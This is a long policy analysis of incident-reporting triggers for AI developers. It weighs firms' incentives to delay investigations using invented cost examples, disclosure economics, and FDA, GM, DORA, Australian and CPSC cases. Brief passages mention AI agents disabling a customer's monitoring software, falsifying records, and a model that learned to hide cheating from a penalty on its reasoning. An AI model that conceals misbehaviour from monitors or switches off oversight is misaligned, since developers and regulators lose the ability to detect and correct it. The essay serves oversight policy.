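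## Whether a trigger gives firms a reason to delay investigating

Those who favor waiting until a firm has reached its own conclusion assume that it will do so as fast as it reasonably can. Critics of determination triggers doubt this, because a firm that would rather not report has a reason to delay the finding that would require it to report.

### The argument for expecting delay

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

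1. Reporting an incident is costly to the firm.
2. Under a determination trigger, the firm bears that cost only after it finds that the incident is reportable.
3. The firm controls when it makes the finding.
4. The firm therefore gains by waiting.

Reporting an incident usually exposes a firm to consequences such as officials' questions, lawyers' fees, lost customers and lawsuits that use the report as evidence. But firms sometimes fear the consequences of not reporting more, which gives them a reason to decide too early that an incident is reportable. The sponsors of cancer drug trials, who work under a determination trigger, flooded the FDA with reports.

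A firm has to report only after it makes a finding, but some of the benefits of investigating also come only then. A firm that finds a fault can repair it before it hurts anyone else, which limits what the firm may owe. If a developer leaves a faulty agent running for a month, the agent may harm more people, all of whom will ask what the developer knew. This objection is strong when the fault is still doing damage, but weak when the model was a research prototype that the firm has already taken out of use. Engineers can also patch the software while the firm's lawyers leave open the legal question of how to classify the fault.

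A firm does not fully control the timing, because alerts, messages and meeting invitations have timestamps that can reveal a delay. A court may also ask when the firm *should* have decided, as the judge did in the General Motors brake case. But somebody has to ask for the records, and the reports that California and New York require need not state when the firm discovered the incident. An engineer who disagrees with the delay can also go to the press. However, a manager may gain from a delay that hurts the firm if she expects to change jobs before anyone finds out.

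The best objection to the conclusion is that a firm fares worse when somebody else exposes an incident than when it reports the incident itself. Cruise lost its California permits after regulators concluded that it had hidden what its robotaxi did, and a complete report on the first day would surely have harmed it less. But a firm suffers this greater harm only if someone exposes it, so its decision depends on how likely that is.

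### When waiting pays

In this invented example, a developer's monitor flags an odd episode, and the firm puts the chance that it is reportable at 0.4. A reportable incident would cost the firm $10 million whether the firm reports it or someone else exposes it. Investigating costs $0.5 million and lets the firm repair the fault early, which is worth $2 million. No report is due until the firm makes a determination.

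If the firm investigates and reports when it has to, its expected result is:

2 − 0.5 − (0.4 × 10) = −2.5

If it waits, it loses money only when the incident was reportable and someone exposes it. With *q* as the chance of exposure and *F* as the fine for not reporting, the expected result is:

−*q* × 0.4 × (10 + *F*)

If *q* is 0.2 and the fine is 1, New York's maximum for a first violation, waiting costs 0.88 on average, 1.62 less than investigating. Waiting stays cheaper until *q* reaches a break-even point of 0.57. The maximum fine for a later violation, 3, lowers that point only to 0.48, because even the higher fine is small beside the other costs. If a court held that a firm that never made a determination owed no fine, the break-even point would rise to 0.63.

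| Change to the example (*F* = 1 unless stated) | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Later violation in New York, *F* = 3 | 0.48 |
| Exposure by someone else costs 20, not 10 | 0.30 |
| Daily fines that reach 30, as the FRONTIER Act would allow after 30 days | 0.16 |
| Early repair is worth 5, not 2 | Waiting never pays |
| Reporting costs 3, not 10 | Waiting never pays |

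In the last two rows, investigating leaves the firm better off even if outsiders would never have found out about the incident. So the delay argument applies only to incidents where a report would hurt the firm, repair isn't urgent and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

The firm also has a more tempting option, which is to investigate, repair the fault and never decide whether the incident was reportable. It then keeps the benefit of the repair and has no report to file:

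2 − 0.5 − (*q* × 0.4 × 11) = 1.5 − 4.4*q*

This is better for the firm than an honest determination until the chance of exposure reaches 0.91. The true break-even point is probably lower, because more people know about a fault once it is repaired. Even so, a determination trigger seems more likely to delay the legal classification than the engineering work.

A reasonable-belief trigger removes most of the advantage of a quiet repair, because the deadline starts running once the engineers learn enough to form that belief. But the firm can still choose not to investigate, and the break-even point for that choice is again 0.57.

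Now suppose the law requires a report on suspicion, so the flag alone is enough. If the firm reports and leaves the matter unresolved, it loses 5 as officials keep asking questions and customers grow nervous. If it investigates instead, its expected loss is 2.5, assuming it loses nothing from a suspicion it clears up. Investigating is now the better choice, and it would be whenever the firm would lose more than 2.5 from an unresolved report. But if officials file the reports unread, the firm loses almost nothing by leaving one unresolved, and it can report its suspicion without investigating.

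No firm knows these probabilities, and few would do the calculation. The example still shows that the size of New York's fines matters less than the chance of exposure.

### What economists have made of deliberate ignorance

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) study a similar incentive in product testing. They model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Consumers can't see the risk or whether a firm has tested for it. A firm that tests must publish the result if disclosure is mandatory, but it can stay silent if disclosure is voluntary, so consumers can't tell whether a silent firm found something bad or never looked.

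In an example with invented numbers, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the firm earns 12 if consumers learn it is safe and 2 if they learn it is dangerous. Under mandatory disclosure, consumers assume that an untested product carries the average risk, and a firm that doesn't test earns 6. Testing raises its expected earnings to 7, so a test is worth 1. Under voluntary disclosure, consumers distrust silence a little, and a silent firm earns 5. But a firm that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, which earns it 8.5 on average, so a test is worth 3.5. If a test costs 2, the firm will run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

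In the model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure discourages testing, but it lets consumers see bad news that firms would otherwise hide. The two regimes lead to the same outcome if firms must compensate everyone their products injure, however careful the firms were. Mandatory disclosure would also stop discouraging testing if the government could control how much firms test. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that it can do this well, and cite a US rule that makes bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

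The problem is probably worse in incident reporting than the model suggests, because a product test can produce results that help sales, while an incident investigation can at best clear the firm. That is worth little if nobody outside the firm suspects it of anything.

Earlier work gives the delay argument only mixed support. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied disclosure when testing is free, so a firm's only reason to decline a test is to avoid the answer. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure leads people to investigate too much before they sell, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. On that view, some of the investigation that a disclosure duty discourages wasn't worth doing.

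Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that Shavell's finding in favour of mandatory disclosure depends on the seller and buyer starting out equally informed. Mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when the seller knows more even before investigating. An AI developer with a flagged transcript is in that position, because the regulator doesn't know the transcript exists.

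Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that a government can encourage firms to report their own violations without weakening deterrence. If a firm faces a fine of 10 and a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine is 2, so an offer to settle for slightly less than 2 should persuade it to come forward. The government also saves the cost of investigating. But the offer works only if the firm already knows about its violation.

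*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) deals with firms that don't yet know whether they have violated a rule. Commentators had suggested that firms audit their own compliance with environmental rules too rarely, for fear that regulators would use the findings against them. A rule therefore has to give firms reasons both to look for problems and to fix them. Pfaff and Sanchirico found the conventional remedies inadequate and proposed making the fine depend on how hard the firm had investigated. A firm that looked and found a violation would then be better off than one that had avoided looking. In a 2004 follow-up, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, they found that the violations firms disclosed under a US policy of lower penalties for self-disclosure were minor compared with those that government inspectors found. Firms may have been disclosing selectively, or small violations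 may be more common.

Raising fines for silence is the obvious alternative, and the invented example suggests that it helps. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It models sellers who owe damages if they hide what they know about an asset's value, and finds that they disclose less often when the damages or the chance of being caught increase. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has kept quiet. The result shouldn't worry legislatures much, since regulators don't buy anything from the firms that report to them.

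### Late reports on medicines

None of these models shows how often firms delay. The largest bodies of evidence come from US reports on medicines and medical devices, where researchers can compare the date a manufacturer heard of a problem with the date the FDA did.

In a 2015 letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Pinar Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined more than 1.6 million urgent drug reports that the FDA had received between January 2004 and June 2014, counting only first reports. About 9.94% of these, or 160,383, missed the 15-day deadline, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015). Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* states that 5.2% of all the reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.2% took 91 to 180 days, and 2.5% took longer.

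Roughly 12% of reports involving a death were late, compared with 9% of other reports. According to Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, 6.4% of reports involving a death took 16 to 90 days and almost 6% took longer. For other reports, the figures were 5.2% and 4%.

This pattern would be expected if companies were holding back their worst news, but also if they were taking more care over deaths. The researchers suggested that manufacturers might have been spending extra time verifying those reports, though the rule doesn't allow for it. Karaca-Mandic told the student newspaper Minnesota Daily that both explanations were possible (*Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*). Her co-author Iván Marinovic was more suspicious. The researchers saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months, because the FDA asks companies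 to pass on what they have heard without judging the cause or even the accuracy.

Marinovic is right that verification can't excuse a six-month delay, but a lost email could explain one as well as a deliberate strategy could. The study shows that companies reported late and gives some reason to suspect they delayed deliberately, but it doesn't prove they did. A useful further test would be whether the late reports of deaths were more complete than the prompt ones, as they should be if companies had spent the time verifying them.

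The true share of late reports may be higher. Andrews notes that companies supply the dates and could record a later date of receipt, or downgrade an event so that it no longer counts as serious. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices.

### Late reports on medical devices

Device manufacturers have 30 days to report after becoming aware of a malfunction, or of a death or serious injury that their device may have helped to cause. A study in *The BMJ* in March 2025 covered 4,432,548 such reports from 3,028 manufacturers, received between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that manufacturers missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million. That total evidently includes 685,094 reports whose dates were missing or invalid. About 600,000 reports (13.5%) were demonstrably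 late, and two-thirds of those took more than six months.

The figures for each kind of event differ from those for drugs:

| Event | All reports | Late reports | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Reports of deaths were late least often here, whereas we would expect them to be late most often if manufacturers were holding back their most damaging news. Companies may put deaths first and leave malfunction reports waiting, as an overworked department would. However, among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. Deliberate delay could explain that difference, but so could the complexity of the devices.

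More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and concerned 13 devices. This suggests serious problems at a few firms and makes it less likely that the whole industry was responding to a common incentive. The researchers could not determine the firms' motives. Although the study is good evidence that reports were late, it is very weak evidence that firms delayed them strategically.

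Neither study tests a determination trigger, because both deadlines run from when the company receives information or becomes aware of it. The researchers could measure lateness only because that date existed. If the deadline had run from each company's own determination, a firm that took six months to make it and then filed within the window would have counted as on time. Switching to a determination trigger could therefore reduce the number of late reports without any report arriving sooner.

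### General Motors and the ignition switch

In the best-documented case of deliberate delay, General Motors took about 20 months to report a vehicle defect under a five-working-day rule with a determination trigger.

The defect was an ignition switch that turned too easily. If a heavy key ring or a jolt moved the key out of the "run" position, the engine could cut out and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash. By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths.

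GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, described to the US Senate a decade of confusion:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | One engineer approves a switch that falls below GM's own specification |
| 2004–05 | Drivers complain of stalling. The engineers investigating don't realise that the airbags will fail too, and treat the problem as an inconvenience |
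| 2006 | The same engineer changes the switch but not its part number, so later investigators think that old and new cars have the same part |
| 2007 | GM staff notice that airbags are failing to inflate. People outside the company connect this to the switch |
| 2011 | GM staff see a pattern and know that the switch may be to blame. An outside lawyer warns of punitive damages |
| 2013 | An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer takes switches apart and finds the change |
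| February 2014 | GM begins the recall |

GM's delay up to about 2011 looks mainly like incompetence. Valukas found no sense of urgency, poor management and "byzantine committee structures", but the engineers who argued over the cost of a repair in 2005 didn't know that lives depended on it. GM was paying Valukas, which is a reason for caution, but his account was unflattering to the company.

According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015), GM staff, including supervisors and company lawyers, knew by the spring of 2012 that the ignition switch could disable airbags. Staff then kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until GM could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem. In an agreement to avoid prosecution, GM admitted failing to disclose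 the defect and forfeited $900 million.

This is strategic delay of the kind that the invented example suggests is most tempting. The investigators already had the important facts, and GM put off the formal decision. The motive was a little different from the one in the delay argument, though. Prosecutors described people who expected to report eventually but wanted to have their answers ready first. A determination trigger makes that kind of delay easy to justify, because people at the firm can tell themselves they are still being thorough.

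NHTSA seems to have understood that a trigger can give firms a reason to delay. Its 2014 *Consent Order* forbids GM from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it hasn't yet identified a defect's precise cause or a remedy. Most of the order's obligations ended after three years, but this one has no end date.

The case also weakens the objection that the risk of exposure deters firms from delaying. GM's civil penalty for late notice was $35 million, then the legal maximum. By September 2015 it had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars compensating victims, in addition to the $900 million. Reporting in 2012 would almost certainly have been cheaper. The people who delayed either misjudged the chance of exposure or weren't thinking about the company's total costs.

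One case can't show how common such conduct is. This one came to light through a lawsuit, and a delay that nobody exposed would not appear in any record.

### Avoidance moves to the stage before the trigger

If the reporting deadline starts when a firm determines that an incident has occurred, a reluctant firm can delay making that determination. Moving the trigger earlier prevents this, but the firm can then avoid whatever step comes just before the new trigger.

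| Trigger | What a reluctant firm can do | What an investigator could find later |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | Assess slowly, or repair the fault and never classify it | Postponed meetings, and engineers' messages that show what they knew |
| Reasonable belief | Leave logs unopened, or spread the facts among teams so that nobody sees the whole | Unread logs, and unusual limits on who could see what |
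| Discovery | Monitor less, or employ fewer reviewers | Budgets and monitor settings, but often no trace of the incident |
| Suspicion | Discourage staff from writing down concerns | Very little, unless somebody talks |
| Occurrence | Argue that the event isn't on the list | The event itself |

Some firms have discouraged employees from putting concerns in writing. A 2008 presentation at GM advised staff to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect. NHTSA later required GM to disavow such statements in its training and to encourage open discussion of safety.

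In the invented example, a suspicion trigger doesn't change the break-even point for a firm that can hide its suspicion. Saying nothing costs the firm 4.4*q*, where *q* is the chance of exposure, and reporting and then investigating costs 2.5, so silence is cheaper until *q* reaches 0.57. But while a firm can benefit under a determination trigger just by being slow, under a suspicion trigger it has to break the law on the first day and rely on every engineer who saw the flag to stay quiet. That is much harder, so far fewer firms would try it.

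Weak monitoring is the most dangerous form of avoidance, because a firm can't repair a fault it doesn't know about, whereas a firm that assesses slowly at least has the facts. This is a good argument against moving the trigger too early, but firms have less incentive to weaken monitoring than to slow assessment. A firm sets its level of monitoring in advance, for every kind of problem at once. Suppose an incident like the one in the example happens once in five years. With a 0.2 chance of exposure, not knowing about it would save the firm about $0.3 million a year on average, but to get that saving the firm would have to accept more undetected theft, misuse and outages. A firm chooses to assess slowly when it already faces one embarrassing incident, with the whole $1.6 million at stake.

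A trigger is more likely to discourage monitoring that has no other commercial purpose. A developer will always want to know if somebody is stealing its model, but it has less reason to fund a study of whether long conversations make some users worse off. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, which found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in 1,000. Anthropic did that study by choice, and a developer might decide not to do the next one if each such finding started a reporting deadline.

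Arnold and Llerena describe a similar effect for risk assessments. If a reporting duty arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to do them badly or not at all.

An accidental gap in monitoring can have the same effect as a deliberate one. Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through a set of criteria for deciding which ones to escalate to other countries. They concluded that such criteria depend on who can detect what, and that a threshold can't work if it requires data nobody holds. A regulator looking at a missed incident would struggle to tell whether the firm had avoided collecting the data or had never thought to collect it.

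### AI developers hold most of the early evidence

Airlines can't hide a crash, and a patient harmed by a drug can complain to the FDA directly, but early evidence about an AI incident is usually in the developer's logs. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack the records that would explain what an agent did, such as its written reasoning, because contributions are voluntary and the records are sensitive. Users sometimes hold part of the evidence. One man gave an agent remote access to his computer, and the agent made so many changes that the machine stopped working. But he could report only what had happened to his machine, not how many other users had the same problem.

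The chance of exposure therefore varies widely with the kind of incident. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face breach secret, because the victim detected and announced it, but OpenAI might have hidden its own role for longer. The Philadelphia police couldn't tell that a model had written the false tip, and one of the Anthropic intrusions went unnoticed for about seven months. If a model falsifies records inside its developer's own network, the chance of exposure may be close to zero unless an employee speaks out.

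The argument that a trigger gives firms a reason to delay investigating is strongest for deception, the category of incident that outsiders are least likely to see. Whether an episode counts as deception is a matter of opinion, so a firm can consider the question for a long time without looking dishonest.

The state definitions are narrow, which weakens the reason to delay in most cases. In the invented example, the chance that the episode was reportable was 0.4. Most odd episodes at an AI developer will be far less likely than that to meet the definition. When the chance is below 0.15, the firm gains from investigating even if nobody would ever have found out, because it will probably get the benefit of the repair without having to report anything. So these laws give developers little reason to avoid investigating ordinary oddities. But the reason to delay grows as evidence of a reportable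 incident mounts, which is when a regulator would most want the firm to investigate quickly.

Developers have recently been more willing to investigate and disclose incidents than the argument would predict. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after finding the link, and Anthropic searched its own transcripts for more incidents and published the results. Both companies have reputations to protect, and many of their staff care about safety. But Hugging Face had already made its breach public, and Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when keeping quiet had become riskier. It was also doubtful that any state law required a report. Because the developers in these cases investigated when a finding had no clear legal consequence, the cases can't show what developers will do when a finding starts a 72-hour deadline.

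A developer can also lose evidence through the way it trains its models. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for reasoning about how to cheat on its tasks. With strong enough penalties, the model could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A developer might train a model this way for good reasons and still make misbehaviour harder to detect. It would then file fewer reports, and none would count as late if the clock starts only when the firm knows of an incident.

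## Deadlines on the investigation itself

A legislature can let a firm investigate before reporting but limit how long the investigation takes, as the EU AI Act's reporting deadlines are meant to do. This is a middle option between requiring a report at the first suspicion and waiting for the firm to finish its inquiry. Four rules from other industries set such limits, and they differ most in what happens if the firm still has no answer when time runs out.

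### Two clocks for European financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), the first notice is due four hours after the firm classifies an incident as major or 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident, whichever is earlier. Only the four-hour deadline depends on the firm's determination.

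Suppose a bank notices at 9 a.m. on Monday that payments are failing. If it classifies the incident as major at noon, the notice is due by 4 p.m. If it doesn't classify the incident as major until 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the notice is due by 9 a.m. that day.

An exception makes the 24-hour limit a weak backstop. A firm that classifies an incident as major after the 24 hours have passed has four hours from the classification to send its notice. If the bank classified the incident at 9:30 a.m. on Tuesday instead of 8 a.m., its notice would be due at 1:30 p.m., so taking 90 minutes longer would gain it four and a half hours. If it took three weeks to classify the incident, the notice would be due four hours after that, and if it never classified the incident as major, it would never have to report it.

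An exception is justified because some incidents start small and become major days later. But as written, it also covers firms that were slow to assess incidents that were major from the start. Limiting the exception to incidents that became major after the first 24 hours would fix most of this problem.

Once a firm has filed the first notice, it must submit an intermediate report within 72 hours, even if nothing has changed, and a final report giving the root causes within a month of the latest intermediate report. A firm that can't meet a deadline must tell the authority before the deadline passes and explain the delay.

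### Thirty days to assess a suspicion

Australia's privacy law has two steps, suspicion and belief, and sets a deadline for the assessment between them but not for the report. Once an organisation is aware of grounds for suspicion, it must take all reasonable steps to finish a "reasonable and expeditious" assessment within 30 days, according to the text on AustLII. The clock stops when the organisation either has grounds for belief or concludes that it doesn't.

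If an organisation still doesn't know on day 30 whether a breach is reportable, the section doesn't require it to tell anyone. It has broken the law only if it failed to take reasonable steps. One company told the privacy regulator, the OAIC, that it couldn't confirm whether a breach was reportable until an analysis was complete, and asked for "10 to 12 weeks", according to iTnews' *Australian authorities tire of excuses, delays on data breach disclosure*. The OAIC expects organisations to assess the impact of a breach during the forensic work or very soon after it.

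### Sixty days, or an interim report

The US nuclear rule 10 CFR Part 21 covers firms that build nuclear facilities or supply safety-related parts for them. It deals with "deviations", which eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* defines as departures from the technical requirements in the purchase contract or design. If a supplier finds that it made a batch of valves from the wrong steel, it has 60 days from discovery to evaluate whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard, even if nobody has been hurt.

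If the supplier concludes that the deviation could create a safety hazard, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer. That person must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within two days and follow up in writing within 30 days. If the supplier can't finish the evaluation in 60 days, it must send the Commission an interim report by then that describes the deviation and gives the expected completion date. The Commission hears about every long investigation this way, including those in which the supplier later finds no hazard. The rule doesn't limit how late the new completion date can be.

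The rule also covers a supplier that doesn't know enough about the plant to judge the danger. The supplier must tell its customers within five working days of deciding that it can't do the evaluation, so that they can do it themselves.

The rule's weak point is its definition of "discovery" as "completion of the documentation" that first identifies the deviation. An engineer may know about the deviation for weeks before anyone finishes the paperwork. The definition gives inspectors a date they can check, but a firm can delay that date by documenting slowly.

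### Ten working days, then presumed knowledge

US makers, importers and sellers of consumer products must "immediately" report a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) interprets this as within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a defect exists. This test is close to the reasonable-belief trigger in New York's AI law.

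A firm that isn't sure whether its information is reportable may investigate, but CPSC's *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019) gives it no more than 10 days, excluding weekends and holidays, unless the firm can show that a longer period is reasonable. After that, the agency treats the firm as knowing everything that a reasonable and diligent investigation would have found. If that knowledge supports the conclusion that the product is hazardous, the 24-hour reporting period starts.

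A toaster maker that receives three complaints of fires and ignores them is therefore in the same position after 10 working days as one that tested the toasters and found the fault. If even a diligent firm would still be uncertain, the agency can't rely on the presumption, though its guidance urges firms to report when in doubt.

### One incident under four rules

We can return to the invented AI agent that switched off part of a customer's monitoring software, and assume that each of these rules covered the incident. Day 0 is a Friday. An engineer reads the alert on Monday, day 3, and her team confirms the outage and writes it up on Thursday, day 6. In this version, a diligent firm recovers the agent's commands and concludes on day 10 that the incident is reportable, while a slow firm does not examine the commands and reaches the same conclusion on day 40.

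| Rule | Report due if the firm concludes on day 10 | Report due if it concludes on day 40 | If it never reaches a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Day 10, within four hours | Day 40, within four hours | No report |
| Australian privacy law | As soon as practicable after day 10 | As soon as practicable after day 40 | No report, but the assessment is overdue after day 33 |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Day 19 | Day 49 | Interim report by day 66 |
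| Consumer product rule | Day 11 | Day 18 | Day 18 |

The slow firm gains 30 days under the first three rules and seven days under the consumer rule. Under the Australian rule, it risks a penalty for an unreasonable assessment, but the authority still learns of the incident late.

A firm could gain more time under the nuclear rule by delaying the write-up until day 26, which would move the interim report to day 86. The consumer rule leaves less room for delay. The CPSC accepts that information may take up to five working days to reach the person responsible for reporting, and a firm could argue that the 10 days begin only then. That would move the deadline from day 18 to day 25. The firm could also argue, perhaps correctly, that an unusual AI failure justifies a longer investigation.

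The consumer rule's advantage depends on whether anyone can establish what a diligent investigation would have found. Engineers can test another toaster from the same batch, but if nobody can reproduce a model's behaviour, the firm and the agency could argue for years about what an investigation would have shown. A 60-day limit avoids that argument because it depends only on whether 60 days have passed without an answer.

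### Making an early report safer to file

These deadlines work better if a firm isn't harmed by reporting before it is certain, so most of the rules keep the first report short and allow corrections. DORA limits the first report to the most significant facts and requires the incident's origin only "where available". Its reporting form also has an entry for reclassifying an incident from major to non-major, which in effect lets a firm withdraw its report. A consumer product firm must correct its full report as it learns more, and the agency can tell the firm that no further information is necessary.

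A report to the CPSC is not an admission of fault. The firm may even deny in the report that its information supports the conclusion that would make reporting mandatory. This lets the firm's lawyers approve a report while its engineers still disagree.

The reports are also confidential at first. According to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, the agency may not publish what a firm has reported unless the firm consents or the agency has filed a complaint about the product, reached a settlement over it, or made a public health or safety finding. This removes much of the fear of a false alarm, but it also makes reports less useful as warnings to others, because the agency generally can't tell one company in a supply chain what another has reported.

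Deadlines that start when a firm learns of an incident are hard to enforce without a record of who knew what and when. The first notice under DORA must include the date and time of detection and how the firm discovered the incident. The CPSC asks for a fuller record, a chronological account that begins with the first information that led to the report. An official can use that account to work out whether a firm was late.

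Part 21 also covers decisions not to report. Firms must keep their evaluations of all deviations for at least five years and let the Commission inspect them. If a firm wrongly dismisses a fault and never reports it, an inspector can still find the firm's written reasons. Evaluating every automated alert would be too burdensome, so the duty has to start later, such as when a person takes an alert seriously.

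Finally, an authority needs to be able to penalise a bad investigation as well as a late report. In Australia, failing to assess a suspected breach is itself a violation, as OAIC's *Data breach incidents* explains. This is close to Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal that a firm's fine should depend on how hard it looked.

### An assessment that finished on time

The first court case to test the Australian duty involved a firm that met the 30-day limit but reached the wrong conclusion. In February 2022 a ransomware group attacked computers that Australian Clinical Labs, a large pathology business, had recently acquired. The timeline comes from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (Halley, 2025).

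| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 February | The attackers threaten to publish data within 48 hours. An outside security firm calls this "merely a scare tactic" |
| 1 March | The security firm stops looking for stolen data |
| 21 March | The company has concluded that it has no reportable breach |
| 25 March | A government cybersecurity agency warns the company that it may have to notify. The company replies that it doesn't believe anyone took data |
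| 16 June | The agency tells the company that its data is on the dark web |
| 10 July | The company notifies the privacy regulator |

The attackers had taken the personal information of more than 223,000 people. The company had concluded that nobody took data, but its evidence was weak because the firewalls on the affected systems kept only an hour of logs. In *OAIC Privacy Act action*, the law firm DMAW Lawyers considers overreliance on the outside security firm a key reason for the late report.

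The court ordered the company to pay A$800,000 for the inadequate assessment and another A$800,000 for the late notice, on top of A$4.2 million for poor security. The company admitted the violations and agreed to the amounts, and the judge accepted that the violations were not deliberate. The case establishes that a company doesn't meet its duty by quickly deciding it has nothing to report if its investigation was poor. But the court imposed the penalties more than three years after the attack, and those for assessment and notice totaled less than 0.2% of the company's revenue in the year of the attack.

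The figures for other organisations are mixed. Technology Decisions' *OAIC data breach report shows key privacy risks* reports that 71% of those that notified in one period did so within 30 days of becoming aware of an incident, down from 75% in the period before. More recently, Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches Statistic Dashboard* describes a rise in reports within 10 days and a fall in those taking more than 30. But the figures leave out organisations that wrongly decided they had nothing to report. Australian Clinical Labs would probably never have appeared in them if the attackers had kept the pathology data to themselves.

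### Penalties for late product reports

The consumer product rule has the best record of enforcement. These are four recent cases:

| Company and product | What happened before it reported | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shimano, bicycle cranksets | Thousands of warranty claims and nine rounds of design or manufacturing changes, 2013–2022 | $11.5 million |
| Daikin, air conditioners | More than a dozen reports of fires, 2017–2023 | $8.5 million |
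| Johnson Health Tech, treadmills | At least 874 reports of faults, 71 of them involving injuries, 2018–2022 | $16.875 million |
| Royal Sovereign, portable air conditioners | At least 12 more fires after a false submission to the agency | $16.025 million, then an $8 million criminal fine |

In Shimano's settlement, published in CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgment, etc* (2026), the charge rested on "actual and presumed knowledge", so the agency didn't have to allege that anyone at Shimano had concluded that the cranksets were defective. The agency's case also included the company's repeated design changes. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) likewise cites two production changes made before the treadmill company reported. Under this rule, repairing a product without reporting the fault becomes evidence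 that the firm knew of it. Shimano admitted no violation, and no court tested the charge.

The cases are less encouraging as evidence of deterrence. These companies had a few weeks to investigate and report but allegedly took years. Johnson Health Tech had already paid two penalties for similar failures (Feldman, 2026, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*). Daikin also had a history of late reporting. In his statement on the Daikin case, Peter Feldman, the agency's acting chairman, conceded that inconsistent penalties had weakened deterrence (Feldman, 2026, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*).

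The maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations is $17.15 million, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance*. That is small compared with the cost of recalling a popular product. Criminal charges can cost a firm more. Royal Sovereign's costs totaled more than $24 million and the company closed permanently, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026).

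Penalty cases can't show how many firms report on time, because agencies don't penalise firms for doing so. A change in the CPSC's practice may allow a better estimate. The agency now says it will review every recall for late reporting, including "Fast Track" recalls, which it used to review less closely, according to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026).

Presuming that a firm knew about a problem can also penalize an honest mistake. One CPSC commissioner approved a $15.8 million settlement but objected that the evidence could support a more innocent explanation, that the company had failed to appreciate the problem (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *$15.8 Million Penalty for Product Safety Violation Highlights Disagreements Within CPSC*). That risk seems acceptable when a firm has hundreds of similar complaints, but it is harder to defend when the firm has a single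 alert of a kind nobody has seen before.

### Are early reports mostly wrong or empty?

A firm that must report before it has finished investigating will sometimes report a problem that turns out not to exist. The CPSC says many of the reports it receives need no corrective action because its staff find no substantial hazard. But a report that a product *may* be dangerous is still accurate if the product turns out to be safe. Whether an early deadline is worthwhile depends on how much work such reports cause and how much sooner reports of real hazards arrive.

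Suppose an office receives 100 early reports a year, 80 of them come to nothing, and each takes an official three hours to read and close. The 80 take 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's time. In return, the office hears of 20 real incidents perhaps a month sooner. With 10,000 reports in the same proportions, the false alarms would take 24,000 hours, the work of about a dozen full-time officials, and the real incidents would be easier to miss. The FDA had this problem when cancer-trial reports swamped it. So the objection is strong against a low reporting threshold but weaker against an early deadline for events that are already serious.

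Regulators can use early reports even when they contain little. A DORA notice filed four hours after classification may not explain why a bank's payments failed, but it must describe the incident, list the countries affected and state which criteria made it major. That is enough for a supervisor to call the bank or check whether others have the same fault. Part 21's interim report contains even less, but it gives a completion date for the investigation, so officials can call if nothing arrives by then.

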